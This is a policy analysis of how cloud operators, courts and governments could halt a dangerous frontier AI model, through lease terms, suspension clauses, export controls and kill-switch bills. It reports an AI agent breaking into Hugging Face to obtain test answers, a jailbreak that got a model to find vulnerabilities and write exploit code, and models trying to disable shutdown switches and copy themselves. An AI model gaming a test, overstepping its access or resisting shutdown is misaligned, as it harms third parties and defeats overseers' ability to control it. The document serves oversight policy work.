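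For a developer that obeys the law but won't stop voluntarily, a binding halt is probably enough, and it requires fewer changes to how engineers work than custody of the checkpoints does. Custody matters more if the developer might move abroad, or if the model is dangerous even on a few servers. Custody has to begin before the first useful checkpoint, because a custodian can't take back a copy that is already off-site.

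## When have operators cut off customers, and what do their contracts allow?

An operator that can switch off a customer's machines may still break its contract by doing so. In May 2026, Elon Musk said that SpaceX could take back computers it leased to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Few operators have publicly claimed such a power over a frontier developer.

### The SpaceX–Anthropic lease

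On May 6, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of power. Anthropic said the machines would improve its service for paying Claude subscribers, so it initially wanted them more for inference than for training.

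Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train its model, Grok. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Grok hadn't used all of the site's capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX also had trouble linking the site to its other data centers because of network delays and mismatched chips. By then, SpaceX had moved its training to the larger Colossus II.

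Musk wrote on X that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic and was impressed. In a second post, he wrote that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Willison (2026) quotes both posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* and calls the second a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later, when it filed to list its shares. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such filings, so the filings are better evidence of the terms than Musk's posts.

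| Term | SpaceX's filings, May and June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 | Musk's posts, May and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion, less in the first two months | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything | Might go up or down on renewal |
| Length | Through May 2029 | Into 2029 | 180 days, possibly renewed |
| Ending the lease | Either side, on 90 days' notice after the first three months | Either side, on 90 days' notice after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 | Either side, on 90 days' notice after the 180 days |
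| Taking back compute over harm | No mention in the published summaries | No mention in the published summaries | SpaceX reserves the right |

Musk gave the 180-day figure in late May, after news reports described a three-year deal. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX’s Data Center* quotes him as saying that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the machines back. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes a later post in which he said the deal might be renewed or end.

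The two accounts differ less than they seem to. According to SpaceX's final prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* by the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), the lease allowed notice after three months. With 90 days' notice, it could end after about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the shortest time the lease could last, while the filing gave the longest. Taken literally, though, his post put the notice period after the 180 days, which would make the minimum about 270. On either reading, SpaceX could eventually end the lease without giving a reason, so it didn't need to show that Claude had harmed anyone.

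The right to reclaim compute over harm is much less certain. Roytburg noted that it wasn't in the press release and that it was unclear whether the contract included it. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had no duty to file the agreements. Cape Fear Advisors reports that one of SpaceX's reasons was that either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences".

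If the right exists, someone has to decide what counts as harming humanity, and Willison presumed it would be Musk. Hardly anyone at SpaceX could overrule him, since he is chief executive and chairman and will control shareholder votes, including the election of the board, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk's post included no test for harm, no standard of evidence and no way for Anthropic to appeal. Gene Munster, an investor who spoke to Roytburg, thought the wording of the provision mattered less than who was running it, because Musk can change his mind.

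### How the lease stands now

The lease has grown since May. Anthropic's listing documents, filed in October, describe several new and amended agreements worth up to $120.5 billion. That total is a ceiling, which the companies can reduce or cancel under certain conditions (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026. The full fee is about $102 million a day, compared with $41 million under the first terms. Musk has since said that Anthropic wants another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX (Seyfferth, *Musk*, 2026). That would be more than thirty times the capacity of Colossus 1.

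The October terms also make it harder for SpaceX to leave. If SpaceX had decided in early December 2026 that Claude was dangerous, and had only the 90-day clause to rely on, it couldn't have ended the first agreement before April 2027 or the second before the end of May. Anthropic could have started a 90-day training run on the day of the decision and finished it weeks before either agreement ended. Even after the fixed periods are over, a 90-day run started on the day SpaceX gives notice could still finish. To stop a run in an emergency, an operator needs a right to suspend service immediately, and nobody outside the two companies knows whether SpaceX has one.

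SpaceX still has a lot of leverage if it is willing to wait. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and took delivery of $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. In the same quarter, SpaceX received about $5.0 billion from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Neither company's filing connects the two figures. If they describe the same lease, SpaceX supplied roughly half of Anthropic's compute by cost. Its share of Anthropic's machines would be smaller, because Anthropic says its short-term compute is significantly more expensive.

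Anthropic has other suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases and must pay much of that even if it uses little of the capacity. Much of this capacity won't be ready for years. The SpaceX lease is the only compute arrangement named in the filing that either side can end on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose those machines before replacements are ready.

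Musk has also promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" if SpaceX needs the machines for itself. This is considerate in a commercial dispute, but an operator can't give the developer that much warning in a safety halt.

### What do standard cloud terms allow?

Cloud contracts usually distinguish termination, which ends the agreement, from suspension, which cuts off service while the agreement continues. The three largest cloud companies publish standard terms for both. In 2025, their main suspension clauses worked roughly as follows.

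| Operator | Grounds for suspension | Notice | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Use that poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to any third party, could harm its systems, or could expose Amazon or others to liability; any breach of the agreement | Takes effect as soon as Amazon gives notice | The customer still owes its fees; Amazon may go on to terminate |
| Google | A breach of the acceptable use policy; use that could harm Google's services or other customers; a suspected break-in; a legal requirement | 24 hours to correct a breach of the policy; none on the other grounds | Google restores service once the customer has fixed the problem |
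| Microsoft | A breach of the acceptable use policy | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately | Microsoft suspends only as much as is reasonably necessary |

Amazon's clause gives the operator the most freedom. Amazon itself decides whether there is a risk, and "any third party" would plausibly include companies whose networks a model was breaking into. It is less clear that the clause covers a training run that has not yet harmed anyone. Amazon would have to argue that the future model was already a security risk, and the developer would reply that it might never release the model.

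Google would have more trouble stopping a training run. Most of its grounds for immediate suspension are threats to its own services or other customers. If a run threatened neither, Google would probably have to find a breach of its acceptable use policy, which prohibits things like illegal activity and malicious software. A model can be dangerous without involving either. Even if Google found a breach, it would have to wait 24 hours before suspending the developer, who would have ample time to copy its checkpoints.

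If a suspension covers storage as well as computing, the developer also loses access to any checkpoints saved with that operator. Amazon's standard terms give customers 30 days to retrieve their data after an ordinary termination, but don't guarantee this if Amazon terminates for cause. An operator may therefore already be able to keep a developer from its checkpoints, unless the developer has copies elsewhere.

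Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, so the standard terms are only a guide to the rights operators like to reserve. Most of what becomes public about the large deals concerns money and delivery. Google, for example, rents machines from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, either side can end that agreement on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026, and Google could have ended it earlier if SpaceX had failed to deliver 110,000 GPUs by the end of September. Those terms protect a customer whose machines arrive late, but they don't address what an operator can do if it thinks its customer's model is dangerous.

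### Amazon's suspension of Parler

The best-known court test of a suspension clause involved Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives that ran on Amazon's cloud. Over several weeks from mid-November 2020, Amazon sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler removed some but had a large backlog, and proposed to rely on volunteers to moderate the rest.

On January 9, 2021, three days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its account at the end of the next day. Parler went offline in the early hours of January 11. Parler's users could see the posts that served as evidence and had been reporting them, so Amazon didn't need to search private files. Amazon offered to preserve Parler's data and help move it elsewhere.

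Parler sued the same day. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach and that Amazon had conspired with Twitter, another Amazon customer, to remove a competitor. On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein of the federal district court in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore service. The contract gave customers 30 days to correct some breaches, but it also let Amazon suspend a customer immediately for any breach and terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. Parler hadn't denied that it was violating the agreement. Rothstein found very little evidence of a conspiracy, and held that the public interest didn't favor forcing Amazon to host violent posts.

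The ruling is useful to an operator considering a halt mainly because the customer stayed offline while the parties argued. A developer in Parler's position would lose weeks of computing even if it eventually won. But the ruling is a weak precedent. Rothstein decided only whether to order Amazon to restore service right away, not who was right in the end, and Amazon could easily show Parler's breach by pointing to the posts. An operator that stopped a training run would have to rely on evidence that is much harder to interpret, such as test results for an unfinished model, and the developer would certainly deny any breach. If a court later found the suspension unjustified, the damages on a contract of $3.1 billion a month could be enormous.

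Parler was offline for about five weeks. Its chief executive, John Matze, said many other suppliers dropped the company at the same time, and Apple and Google removed its app from their stores. Parler came back on February 15 with a small hosting company, SkySilk. A social network can run on ordinary servers, which hundreds of companies rent out. A developer that needed 100,000 linked accelerators would have far fewer suppliers to choose from, but unlike Parler it would probably already have contracts with several of them.

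### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's case is closer to the problem of a dangerous model, because the suspected harm was in data that Microsoft had promised not to read. In August 2025, the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the material was in a data center in the Netherlands.

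Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products after complaints from employees and the public. In May 2025, it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review.

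On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He said the review relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and did not access the customer's content. The records supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity.

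So an operator can act on a customer's misuse without reading the customer's data. Microsoft acted on records of what the customer used, how much, and where, and an operator would have similar records of a training run. But Microsoft's records became evidence of surveillance only after journalists, relying partly on people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, reported what the storage was for. An operator that saw an unusually large training run would need a similar source, perhaps a worried employee of the developer, to learn that the model was dangerous.

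The cutoff came about seven weeks after the first report, too late to keep the data in place. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A trillion-weight model's checkpoint is less than 1/500 that size, so a developer that learned from the press of its operator's review could easily move a checkpoint before the review ended.

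### Has an operator ever stopped a dangerous training run?

No operator is publicly known to have stopped a training run on safety grounds. It might have happened in private, since neither the operator nor the developer would have much reason to announce it. But a large halt would be hard to keep secret for long, because it would idle many expensive machines and the developer's staff would notice.

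Parler and Unit 8200 were both using the services when operators cut them off, and outsiders had already described the harm. These conditions are more likely to hold for a deployed model than for one in training. If a company's deployed model were breaking into hospitals' computers, the victims could supply evidence, and the operator could rely on an ordinary clause about security risks. During training there are usually no victims, so the operator would have to act on a prediction of harm.

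Public pressure also contributed to both decisions. Amazon acted within days of the attack on the Capitol, and Microsoft acted after months of protests, some by its own employees. Neither company had to give up an important customer. SpaceX received about a third of its third-quarter revenue from a customer Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, and would find it much harder to cut that customer off.

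## Who could order a halt under present and proposed law?

Under a government order, an operator would not have to decide for itself to cut off a valuable customer, and would probably avoid much of the legal risk. No American official has a general power to stop an AI model. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to nearly the same effect. Within hours of its letter to Anthropic, the company's two newest models were offline worldwide.

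### How the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

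The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* repeats a claim by a source close to Anthropic that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in that time,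 so it cut off everyone, including American customers the order didn't cover.

Amazon, which had found the jailbreak, also invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computers and resells its models. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces the notice Amazon sent its cloud customers at 9:26 p.m., about four hours after the letter arrived, saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models in all regions. Amazon therefore shut down a model on its own machines at the developer's request. Google and Microsoft sold Fable 5 too, and Anthropic later had to restore access on all three clouds. Because Anthropic cooperated, one letter was enough to stop a model that several companies were serving.

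If Anthropic had refused, Commerce could have tried sending similar letters to the cloud companies. Export regulations also prohibit anyone from knowingly servicing a transaction that violates them, so Amazon would have taken a legal risk by continuing to serve the model. Both routes depend on the disputed claim that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the letter. By then, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models and trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless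 coding requests.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that the halt prevented little harm. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the government never published evidence for its view.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two legal grounds in it. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered all foreign nationals and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second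 is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department's export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

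Commerce could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on many of Fable's answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument weak. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers, such as those that help with cyberattacks, may themselves be controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole.

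Anthropic had few ways to appeal. A company can ask the Commerce Department to reconsider, but the order stays in force unless the department suspends it. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company that sues is mostly limited to claiming that the order is unconstitutional or clearly beyond the department's powers. On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

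Export law is poorly suited to stopping a training run, because training a model in an American data center exports nothing. The weights are probably controlled technology, so the Commerce Department could bar a developer's foreign employees from working with them. That might badly slow a project, but the developer could continue with its other staff. Rozenshtein warns that such a ban could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

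The June order also contradicted the government's policy. The Transformer opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days before the order, the White House had chosen voluntary reviews of new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write standards and a procedure.

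### Who would hold the power under other laws?

The table compares the export-control power with the main alternatives as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure and status | Who could order a halt | Trigger | Models in training or internal use | Operators | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls (in force) | Commerce Department | National-security concern about an export | Only by barring foreign staff | Possibly, if they receive their own letter | To the department; limited court review; the order stays in force |
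| AI Kill Switch Act (in a House committee) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" outside testing | Training probably not; internal use unclear | Only if they also sell access to the model | To the Secretary, then a federal appeals court; a petition to the Secretary doesn't suspend the order |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill, not passed) | No one directly; the bill bans release | Developer doesn't take part in federal testing | Testing only; no ban on training or internal use | No | No special procedure |
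| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | A court, at the attorney general's request | A violation of the bill | Yes | Yes, they had to be able to shut down a customer's machines | Ordinary court appeals |
| California's November 2026 recommendations (not law) | The state | An emergency | Testing during training; possible limits on self-improving AI | No stated duty | Not yet specified |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | Mostly not | No | EU courts; the order stays in force unless a court suspends it |

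### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the break-in and to the Fable 5 dispute, in which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

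Large AI companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down their models, stop inference and cut off users. They would also have 15 days to report serious incidents. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use any of these controls, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds:

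- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer, or the company running it, didn't intend.

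Only the second kind requires actual harm, so the Secretary could often act before anyone was hurt. The fourth is so broad that it might cover a coding agent that deleted a customer's files to finish its task sooner, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate. But something must already have happened, so test results showing that a model could help build a biological weapon would not be enough for an order.

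All four exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during such a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the agent reached another company's computers. OpenAI could reply that the exercise was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

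The Fable 5 case fits even less well. Amazon's researchers were testing the model, they caused no known damage, and Fable 5 did what they asked. The Secretary might therefore be unable to use the bill in either case its sponsors cite.

### Would the Act reach an unreleased model?

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Heim and colleagues' example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, with 60,000 H100s working for 90 days, gives an idea of how large that is:

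60,000 × 90 days × 24 hours = 129.6 million H100-hours

$100 million ÷ 129.6 million hours ≈ $0.77 per hour

Such a run would meet the $100 million threshold at any price above 77 cents per H100-hour, and cloud providers have generally charged considerably more. If computing becomes cheaper, though, $100 million will buy a larger run, and the bill will exempt more powerful models.

To be covered, a company must also operate such a system, make "such technology" available to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that sold nothing and used its model only for its own research would be exempt, however dangerous the model was.

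The bill is less clear about a company like OpenAI, which sells some models and keeps others to itself. If "such technology" means one particular model, an unreleased model is exempt because nobody outside the company can use it. But a newly released model would be exempt too. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025 and couldn't have met the revenue test before 2027. Congress can hardly intend to exempt every new model in its first months.

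The conditions make more sense if they apply to a company's AI business as a whole. OpenAI would then qualify through ChatGPT, and the Secretary could give it orders about any of its models that passed the $100 million test, including unreleased ones. A court might well disagree, since the bill's wording supports either reading. The Secretary could settle the question by rule, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

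A bigger gap is that the listed actions do not mention training runs. They concern inference, users' access and shutting down the technology. The Secretary might argue that shutting down a model includes stopping its further training, but an unfinished model that nobody has used is unlikely to have caused an incident outside a test.

### Would it bind a cloud company?

The bill comes closest to an independent halt when it covers a cloud company that resells a developer's model. Amazon, for example, runs Anthropic's models and sells access to them, so it would meet the first two conditions. It would be covered if it had also earned $500 million from those sales in the previous year. The Secretary could then order Amazon directly, without going through Anthropic, to stop serving a model.

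An operator that only rents out machines, as Oracle does for OpenAI, would probably not be covered, because it provides computers rather than access to the model. A colocation landlord is even further outside the definition. The bill relies on the developer's own shutdown system and gives no official the power to order such an operator to turn off its machines. This omission is serious if a model has disabled the developer's controls. Semafor notes that models have already tried to disable shutdown switches and copy themselves elsewhere.

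If the developer refuses to obey, one of the government's two main remedies is a fine. After a hearing, the Secretary can fine it up to $20 million for each day it defies an emergency order, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. Ninety days of defiance would cost at most $1.8 billion. Anthropic's lease costs about twice that over 90 days, at the $1.25 billion a month given in SpaceX's filing, so a developer that thought its lead was at stake might prefer the fine.

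The other remedy is a lawsuit by the Attorney General, which could be more effective. A federal court's order binds the company and anyone else who knows of the order and actively helps violate it. A cloud operator that kept a forbidden model running after learning of the order could therefore be in contempt of court. But a lawsuit takes time, and the Attorney General would first have to convince a judge.

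An order would be in effect while the company appealed. The company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Nothing in the bill prevents that court from suspending the order, but the company would have to persuade it to.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when all unpassed bills expire. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, and they take control of the House in January, so he'll be well placed to reintroduce it.

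### Federal bills on testing and transparency

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bar developers from releasing a model unless they took part in federal testing. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists loss of control and "scheming behavior" among the dangers the bill addresses. The Energy Department would run the tests and could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

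Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this bill would give officials evidence about a model before the public could use it. But it would ban only release, so a developer could keep training the model and using it internally. If the tests went badly, the department would have no explicit power to order a halt. The bill, which Congress has not passed, also puts no duties on operators.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It matters for a halt mainly because, as introduced, it would prevent states from adding substantive obligations of their own in those areas, a restriction that would affect California most. Trahan published an outline on November 19 that would let stricter state laws stand, but nobody had released matching bill text by the end of the month.

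### California's vetoed bill and its new proposals

The California Legislature has come closer than Congress to making operators responsible for a halt. In August 2024, it passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training began, the bill required a developer to have the ability to shut down the training run and any copies of the model under its control.

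The bill also had a separate section for anyone who operated a computing cluster with very fast internal links and a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. In terms of the accelerators used in earlier examples, that is

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 accelerators

though newer chips would reach it in smaller numbers. If a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to verify the customer's identity, assess whether it intended to train one, and keep records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

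The operator's duty didn't depend on release, so it would have covered models in training and models that a company used only internally. It would also have covered cases where the developer refused to cooperate. But the bill didn't specify when the operator should use its shutdown capability, and it gave no official the power to order an immediate halt. The attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

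Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. He was criticising the bill's scope and didn't single out the operators' shutdown duty.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, contains no such duty. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even 24 hours could be too slow for a halt, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in a single evening.

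The 2026 hacking incidents led Newsom to reconsider a shutdown requirement. On September 18, he signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which asked a state agency for recommendations on several changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models. An independent organisation would regularly check the switch, but the order did not give anyone the power to use it.

The agency's recommendations, published on November 18, go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. Under the recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and independent testers would examine models during training as well as after release. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. That limit would apply to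 work inside a company, which most of the other measures barely cover.

The shutdown duty would fall on the AI companies. California is well placed to give them orders, since 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there, according to Newsom's order. It has less power over data center operators, because many of the big data centers are in other states. California could order Anthropic, in San Francisco, to stop using SpaceX's machines in Memphis, but an order requiring SpaceX to switch them off would be much harder to defend in court.

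None of the recommendations is law yet. The legislature would have to turn them into a bill, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

### What can the European Commission do?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

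The Commission can act without waiting for an accident. A breach of the developer's duties can be enough, as can an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. But the Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, and the company normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, though the Commission can shorten this in an urgent case. The company can then challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but it stays in force unless they suspend it.

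The Act mostly excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It also exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, unless they affect people's rights or a product or service for others depends on them. The Commission therefore has little power over a training run for a new model, even inside Europe.

The Commission's orders go to the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. An operator that only supplies machines has no duty under these rules to shut them down. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model, Anthropic would have to ask Amazon, Google and Microsoft to remove it from their European services, much as it did worldwide in June. The same model could keep running in Virginia for American customers.

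## Are operators independent enough, and would they bear the cost of a halt?

No American or European law now in force expressly requires an operator to switch off a dangerous model. Without an order, an operator would weigh its own gains and losses, and most companies that host frontier models would lose a lot from a halt. The table lists today's main arrangements, roughly from least to most independent.

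| Arrangement | Examples | Reason to keep the machines running | What else could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the site | Google, Meta, SpaceX (for Grok) | The model is the company's own product | Nobody outside the company has a switch |
| The operator invests in its customer | Microsoft in OpenAI; Amazon and Google in Anthropic | Rent, the value of its shares, and often a cut of the customer's sales | The operator may play down a warning to protect its shares |
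| The operator competes with its customer | Google and SpaceX with Anthropic | Rent | The operator may halt a rival without good reason |
| The operator depends on a few tenants | Oracle on OpenAI; CoreWeave on customers it doesn't name | Rent that it needs to pay for its data centers | The customer can put pressure on the operator |

The categories overlap, and Google fits the first three.

### Landlords with shares in their tenants

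Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, and Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). In November, Anthropic projected that after its stock market listing, Amazon would own 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent. These shares generally carry no votes, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders would hold 50.1 percent of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon and Google therefore can't use their shares to make Anthropic stop a run, but they would lose money if a halt lowered the share price.

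In a halt, Amazon could lose more from a fall in the value of its Anthropic stake than from lost rent. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. At that valuation, Amazon's projected stake would be worth about $142 billion, while the cloud commitment averages $11 billion a year. A halt that took 5 percent off Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $7 billion on paper.

The cloud companies also keep a fee when they resell Anthropic's models. These sales brought in about $7.8 billion, or 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." PitchBook (2026) warned Anthropic's prospective investors that if Amazon or Google pulled back, Anthropic would suffer as a business and as an investment. Either company could therefore put a lot of pressure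 on Anthropic, but at considerable cost to itself.

Microsoft has similar ties to OpenAI. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the company, which later fundraising may have reduced, and a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). OpenAI owed Microsoft another $6 billion at the end of June (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*).

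Microsoft could survive the loss of 11 percent of its revenue, but its AI business would suffer much more. *Around 70% of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an analysis that attributes about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft has also promised up to $5 billion to Anthropic, which committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft would therefore have a financial interest in either company's model.

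### Operators that live on a few tenants

Oracle looks more independent, since it doesn't build frontier models and isn't known to own a large part of OpenAI. OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, so Oracle has already been in a position to halt a frontier training run. But Scott (2026), in *Oracle Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*, puts OpenAI's contract with Oracle at $300 billion over five years, an average of $164 million a day. Oracle is building the data centers partly with borrowed money. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, reports that Oracle doesn't expect to take in more cash than it spends until the second half of its 2028 financial year. If OpenAI stopped paying before then, Oracle would still owe its lenders.

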